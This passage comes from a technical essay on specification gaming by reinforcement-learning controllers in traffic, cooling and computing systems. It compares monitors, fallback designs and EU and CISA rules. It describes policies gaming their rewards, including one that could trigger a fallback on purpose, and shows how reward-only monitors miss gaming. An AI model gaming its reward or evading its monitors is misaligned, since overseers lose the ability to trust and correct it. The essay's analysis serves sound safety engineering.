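| High-speed | +1% to +3% | No change | No change | No change |
| Combined | −17% to −23% | −2% | No change | No change |

The low-speed policy worked well in traffic waves. On an open road, where there were no waves to smooth, it saved fuel by slowing traffic from 72 mph to about 50 mph. This comes close to specification gaming, because the project aimed to save fuel by smoothing traffic, not by making everyone drive slowly. A team that looked only at fuel would have picked this policy. Lee and colleagues also measured speed and throughput, and they wanted a controller that didn't worsen fuel use, speed or throughput on an open road. The combined controller kept nearly all of the fuel savings in waves and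 matched the high-speed policy on the open road.

### What the cameras recorded

Along four miles of the highway, 276 roadside cameras tracked every vehicle, including those in other lanes. Lee and colleagues then estimated fuel use from the vehicles' movements. They present their findings as first insights and give no percentage for the fuel saved.

The test cars didn't eliminate the waves, and the team hadn't expected so few cars to do so. On November 16, the controllers were on only 38% of the time. At about 8:25 that morning, fuel use was especially high on a stretch of road where a group of test cars all had their controllers off. On November 17, the controllers were on 78% of the time, and no comparably large area of high fuel use appeared. In another case, a wave shrank as two active cars passed through it, grew as four inactive ones did, and shrank again when more active cars arrived.

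These observations fit the theory, but they are weak evidence of a benefit. Traffic varies from day to day, and the researchers chose the examples after seeing the data. Drivers may also be more likely to switch off cruise control in heavy traffic, in which case the congestion would explain the inactive controllers. Switching the controllers on and off at random times would give a better estimate of their effect.

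*Traffic Smoothing Using Explicit Local Controllers* reports that one car in the same trial reduced swings in speed during rush hour. That car used a hand-designed controller, so the result supports the idea that automated cars can smooth traffic, but not that the learned policy does.

None of these accounts reports specification gaming on the highway. The team saw that sending all 100 cars around a single loop would probably jam an exit ramp for other drivers, so it split them between two routes.

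### Shortcuts that designers can and can't foresee

The Interstate 24 team could work out some shortcuts by reading the reward. For example, if the reward counts only fuel use, the best policy is to park. The blocked ramp is harder to predict because average speed sounds like a sensible goal, and policies rewarded for it behaved well on small road networks. An engineer who tested the reward on one of those networks would have approved it.

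Pan and colleagues chose flawed rewards on purpose, so their results don't show how often careful designers would overlook such a problem. But even though the Interstate 24 team had penalized the shortcuts it expected, one of its policies crawled along an open road. Researchers could recognize the bad policy in each project because they had measured more than the proxy. Pan and colleagues had measured commute time, and the Interstate 24 team had measured speed on an open road.

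Such checks can only find harm that the test can show. The simulator for Interstate 24 had a single lane and no ramps, so it couldn't have shown whether a policy delayed drivers waiting to join the highway. Engineers would also need to repeat the checks whenever they enlarge the neural network or train it for longer, because a larger one can behave quite differently under the same reward.

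## How the monitoring and fallback designs compare

The table compares the monitoring and fallback designs of the two traffic projects with those of the other main cases. A dash means that the published accounts describe no such design or that a simulation didn't need one.

| Case | Rewarded | Left out | How a problem came to light | Evidence | Monitor | Fallback | Who could restore learned control |
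|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centers (2018) | Low predicted energy use | Possibly server fans | No gaming reported | Live deployment | Limits checked in the cloud and on site | Existing rules | – |
| BCOOLER (Trane sites) | Low chiller-plant energy use | Fans inside the buildings | No gaming reported | Live trial | Limits on forecasts and readings | Old rules | Trane's staff, by hand |
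| DeepRM (job scheduling) | Low mean slowdown | Long jobs as a group | Separate results for long jobs | Simulation | – | – | – |
| Rossi's autoscaler | Low weighted cost | Nearly all the harm from reconfigurations | Count of reconfigurations | Simulation | – | – | – |
| AWARE (autoscaling) | Response time and resource use | Reconfigurations | No gaming reported | Live trial | Average reward and its variation | Standard autoscalers (optional) | The software, based on reward |
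| SmartOverclock | Instructions per second, less a power cost | Whether the instructions do useful work | Designers foresaw it | Live trial on a test server | Checks on data, model, timing and processor activity | Normal speed | The software, once the checks pass |
| SelfTune | Share of background tasks run | Users' response times | No gaming reported | Live deployment | Comparison with unchanged servers | Scheduler's overload rules | – |
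| Aurora (sending rates) | Its own throughput, delay and loss | Other senders | Test on a shared link | Simulation | – | Ordinary protocol (proposed only) | – |
| Pensieve (video) | Bitrate, few stalls, steady quality | Picture quality | Separate measure of the picture | Live trial | Random comparison with other algorithms | – | – |
| DeepThermal (coal plants) | Efficiency and lower NOx | Slow damage to the furnace | No gaming reported | Live trials, then deployment as advice | Plant staff | Manual operation | Plant staff |
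| Grid-switching agents | Spare line capacity or survival | Drift from the standard layout | Review of actions, longer scenarios | Simulation | Alarm to a person (from 2021) | – | – |
| Reactive-power trader | Generators' profit | Harm to the grid | Count of overloads and low voltages | Simulation | – | – | – |
| Blocked ramp | Average speed | Waiting time on the ramp | Commute time | Simulation | Comparison with a trusted policy | – | – |
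| Interstate 24 cars | Low fuel use and smooth driving | Overall traffic flow | Speed on an open road | Simulation, then live trial | Driver and cruise-control limits | Ordinary cruise control | The driver |

The last column matters because a handover that software can reverse is only temporary. SmartOverclock resumes the same policy with the same reward once its checks pass again, whereas BCOOLER stayed off until a person turned it back on.

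### Filtering actions before they run

A filter checks each action the policy proposes and blocks any that would break a limit. It can discard the action and use the policy's next-best one, as BCOOLER's did, or replace it with the closest permitted action. If a chiller's maximum setpoint is 14°C and the policy selects 15°C, the second type of filter sends 14°C. The policy stays in control unless the filter rejects every action.

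As at the Trane sites, a filter can check a limit on a setting directly, but a limit on the result, such as the hall's temperature in ten minutes, requires a forecast. Su and colleagues list several kinds of filter among the methods that can guarantee a hard limit, but warn that the guarantee may not hold on real equipment, which never quite matches the model. The filter therefore needs a safety margin, which reduces performance. If forecasts can be off by 1°C, a filter for a 27°C limit must reject every action with a forecast above 26°C, including some that would have been safe and cheaper.

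Other designs train the policy to respect the limit instead of checking its actions. *Job Scheduling in Datacenters using Constraint Controlled RL* (Venkataswamy, 2022) simulates a scheduler for data centers that run partly on wind and solar power. The operator sets a limit $d$ on the total cost of delayed jobs, $J_C$, and training adjusts the weight of the delay penalty, so the operator doesn't have to guess it. The weight rises with the current excess, $J_C - d$, with the excess accumulated so far, and with any increase in the cost since the last update.

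Su and colleagues class this family of methods with ordinary penalties, which only encourage compliance with constraints. Their description is more accurate than the claim in one of the paper's captions that the policy ensures actions don't violate constraints, because nothing in the design checks an individual action before it runs.

### A trusted controller that takes over near a limit

The Simplex architecture, developed in the 1990s for safety-critical control systems, pairs a complex controller that performs well with one simple enough for engineers to show that it keeps the system safe. A small decision program switches to the simple controller while there is still time to prevent a safety breach.

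In this invented example, a server hall must stay below 27°C. It can warm by at most 0.5°C a minute, and the trusted controller needs four minutes to stop the rise. The switch has to happen at

$$27 - 0.5 \times 4 = 25\,^\circ\text{C}.$$

The trusted controller then runs the hall until it has cooled to, say, 24°C. Without this gap, the two controllers could keep taking over from each other. However, the learned controller can't use the range from 25°C to 27°C, where it might save the most. If the trusted controller needed eight minutes, the switch would have to happen at 23°C. BCOOLER's automatic handover came later, after a reading had broken a limit by more than a set tolerance, which leaves more room for savings but allows a brief breach.

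### Handing back to rules when a backlog grows

*Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) applies a similar idea to a policy that keeps learning while it runs. The paper simulates a load balancer with ten servers. For each request, the policy chooses a server and decides how long to wait before sending a backup copy to another. Backup copies speed up responses when the servers are quiet, but under heavy load they create more work than the servers can finish.

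If any server's queue reaches 100 requests, a simple rule takes over. It sends each request to the shortest queue, makes no backup copies, and stays in control until every queue is empty. The rule eventually clears any backlog, as long as requests arrive more slowly than the servers together can process them.

The researchers suddenly changed the workload three times, and each time the learned policy soon triggered the fallback rule. The longest queue stayed below 300 requests, and response times rarely exceeded the promised 100 milliseconds. Without the fallback, queues began to grow out of control within the first 1% of the run.

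The policy learns to minimize

$$\sum_i (t_i - t_{i-1})\,(M_i + \beta F_i),$$

where $t_i$ is the time of decision $i$, $M_i$ is the number of unfinished requests, and $F_i$ is 1 while the fallback rule is active and 0 otherwise. With $\beta$ = 500, using the rule costs as much as having 500 extra unfinished requests.

Mao and colleagues explain that this penalty is necessary because the rule performs better than an untrained policy. Without the penalty, the learner could game the safety mechanism by quickly overloading a server so that the rule took over and improved its reward. They give this as a reason for the design and don't report that it happened.

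They also prove that forbidding the dangerous states leaves the best policy unchanged, as long as that policy would never have entered them. If the best policy sometimes let a queue grow to 101, the design would lose whatever benefit that brought. The fallback rule sends no backup copies, so the slowest tenth of requests take longer. The learner also has to discard the data from periods when the rule is active. After adapting, the learned policy had response times 9.8% and 11.5% lower than those of the best fixed rule on two of the workloads.

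This approach suits systems in which the effects of a mistake fade, such as a queue that can drain. Mao and colleagues note that a self-driving car, by contrast, has no fallback that is guaranteed to be safe.

### Staged release and alternating comparison

In a staged release, the operator gives the learned controller a small part of the system, then more if the results are good. If the results are bad, the operator returns that part to the old controller, which is still running the rest. Staging delays the full savings. Running the learned controller on a tenth of a site for four weeks and then on half of it for another four gives up the equivalent of 5.6 weeks of full savings. A small stage can also miss problems that appear only at full scale, as with the routing policy that sent every request to one server.

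An alternating comparison, like the one at the Trane sites, returns control to the old rules on a schedule, so the handover doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem. The site loses the reinforcement learning system's savings while the old rules run.

Mao and colleagues suggest triggering the fallback by comparing the two controllers. A video service, for example, could run both continuously on different streams and treat the learned one as unsafe if it performs much worse. But the comparison must include a measure outside the reward, since a policy that games the reward will win any comparison based on it.

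### Why a monitor needs a measurement of its own

Every automatic trigger has the same problem. Gaming raises the reward, so a monitor that uses only the reward and the readings used to calculate it will show an improvement. Switching to the fallback faster or adding a second layer of the same checks doesn't help.

If the monitor and the fallback share a sensor, a fault in it can mislead both. Suppose one server's queue counter in Mao and colleagues' design gets stuck at 5. The trigger would miss the growing queue at that server. If another queue then triggered the fallback, the shortest-queue rule would send even more requests to the server with the broken counter.

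An independent check can measure the same quantity as the reward with a different instrument, or it can measure a different quantity, and these two kinds of check catch different faults. At the Trane sites, for example, a second thermometer could have revealed a faulty supply sensor, but detecting extra fan energy would have required a separate meter.

In this invented example, a load balancer receives 1,000 page requests a minute and can drop some of them. Its reward is the negative of the average response time, in milliseconds, of the requests it answers. An alarm sounds if the average exceeds 200 milliseconds. The operator separately counts pages that finish loading on users' devices.

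| Policy | Average response time | Pages loaded | Useful pages | Original reward | Reward with pages added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 150 ms | 1,000 | 1,000 | −150 | 850 |
| Drops the 50 slowest requests | 120 ms | 950 | 950 | −120 | 830 |
| Sends blank pages for those 50 after 300 ms | 129 ms | 1,000 | 950 | −129 | 871 |

Of the three policies, the one that drops the 50 slowest requests scores highest under the original reward. The alarm does not go off because the average has improved, but the number of loaded pages falls by 50, which reveals the problem.

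The operator then adds one point to the reward for each loaded page. This fixes the original fault, because dropping requests no longer raises the reward. But a blank page also counts as loaded, and the policy that sends blank pages now has the highest reward. The operator can't detect this from the page count, which is back at 1,000.

Adding a good measure to the reward can still be right, but the operator then needs a new measure outside the reward. In this example, someone could open 100 random pages. If 5% of pages are blank, the chance of finding at least one blank page is $1 - 0.95^{100}$, or more than 99%. Engineers can also weaken an independent measure without adding it to the reward, by retraining repeatedly and keeping whichever policy scores best on it. This is a slower form of optimization and can favor the same kinds of loopholes.

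### When tight limits may be enough

This may be too much work for a controller that can only make small changes. If every permitted action is tolerable, gaming can do only limited damage, even if nobody detects it. In the earlier example of a single chiller, the warm-water policy wasted 10 kWh an hour. If energy use rises steadily with water temperature, a controller restricted to 7–9°C could waste only about 3 kWh an hour.

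Modest optimization also helps, because a program that adjusts one setting a day has fewer ways to find a loophole than a large neural network that controls dozens of valves. The live cases in the table partly support this. Most of those controllers had narrow roles or strict limits, and none is known to have caused serious harm by gaming its reward. But several of the published accounts lack the measurements that would reveal a small loss.

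Tight limits also reduce the possible savings, so operators have a reason to loosen them after a few good months. Limits work only if operators know the worst outcome within the permitted range. They can realistically know this for one water temperature, but it is much harder for a trading agent, because the harm falls on a grid that the agent's owner doesn't run. Small losses can also add up, since an extra 3 kWh an hour is about 26,000 kWh a year.

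When a controller manages a single setting and the worst case is known and tolerable, tight limits and an occasional comparison with the old rules are probably enough. A permanent independent measure is easier to justify when the controller manages many settings, affects people outside the company, or gets a larger network or a wider operating range.

### Keeping the fallback usable

A fallback can deteriorate while the learned controller is running. Engineers may replace a chiller or add servers without updating the fallback's rules. If the fallback is manual operation, staff may forget how to do it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight partner agencies, warns that heavy reliance on AI can erode the manual skills that staff need when the AI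 fails. It gives no figures for how quickly this happens.

The newsletter article *What Article 15 actually asks for*, from EU AI Regulation Decoded, argues that an untested fallback is only an assumption. The test conditions also matter. Mao and colleagues require a fallback that can recover from whatever state the system is in when control switches, so a planned handover on a mild day is weak evidence that old cooling rules could cool an overheating hall. Engineers can rehearse the dangerous cases in a simulator and practice ordinary handovers on the real plant.

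Alternating comparisons keep automatic rules in regular use, but staff who only watch the rules run get little manual practice, so they need scheduled sessions operating the equipment themselves. CISA also recommends teaching staff to check an AI system's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings, vibration sensors or their own senses. This would help them decide when to take over, which is a separate skill from running the plant.

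People may also trust the learned controller too much to intervene. The European Union's AI Act addresses this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to make human overseers aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers neglects other causes of the bias, including the system's design and the setting where people use it. An operator who sees dozens of good recommendations a day may stop checking them, even if trained to watch for the bias.

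### What authorities now ask for

On December 3, 2025, CISA and its partners published their guidance on AI in operational technology, the computer systems that monitor or control physical equipment, including building management systems. They recommend testing AI on dedicated infrastructure first, then on realistic systems that aren't in service, and only then in live operation. They also recommend that operators set performance and safety thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, and plan how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies advise limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

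The guidance is voluntary. Its list of risks, which the agencies describe as incomplete, includes poor data, models that become less accurate over time, and unreliable output, but not gaming. The guidance also recommends performance indicators that measure how effective the AI is. If an operator used the reward as one of these indicators, gaming would look like success. The advice to validate output with alternative sensors is more useful for detecting gaming because it calls for separate evidence.

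The European Union's AI Act has binding rules for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, but under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) they don't apply until December 2, 2027. The rules cover AI meant to serve as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarizes Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output, override its decisions, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out the robustness rules, which providers may meet partly through backup or fail-safe plans. Providers of systems that keep learning in service must also reduce the risk that biased outputs distort future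 inputs, a problem related to the one SmartHarvest faced.

Many of the controllers in the table would probably fall outside these rules. Under the 2026 regulation, AI used only to optimize performance in ways unrelated to safety isn't a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives examples from its draft guidelines. A fire-alarm controller in a cloud computing center and software that adjusts traffic lights are covered, but software that optimizes a communications network or forecasts electricity demand isn't.

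The line between the two groups isn't always clear. One of the excluded examples is a system that forecasts imbalances on the electricity grid. The Commission acknowledges that a malfunction could affect grid stability, but excludes the system because it sees no direct link to the potential harm. According to EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the Commission published the draft on May 19, 2026, and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

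Specification gaming does not fit easily under a definition based on a component's safety function or its "failure or malfunctioning". A controller that games its reward may be doing what its training rewarded, on equipment that works properly. A regulator could still call the result a failure if it endangered people, but might have little reason to investigate a cooling plant that only wasted energy.

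The rules also exempt high-risk controllers that operators put into service before December 2, 2027, unless the design changes significantly after that date. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case.
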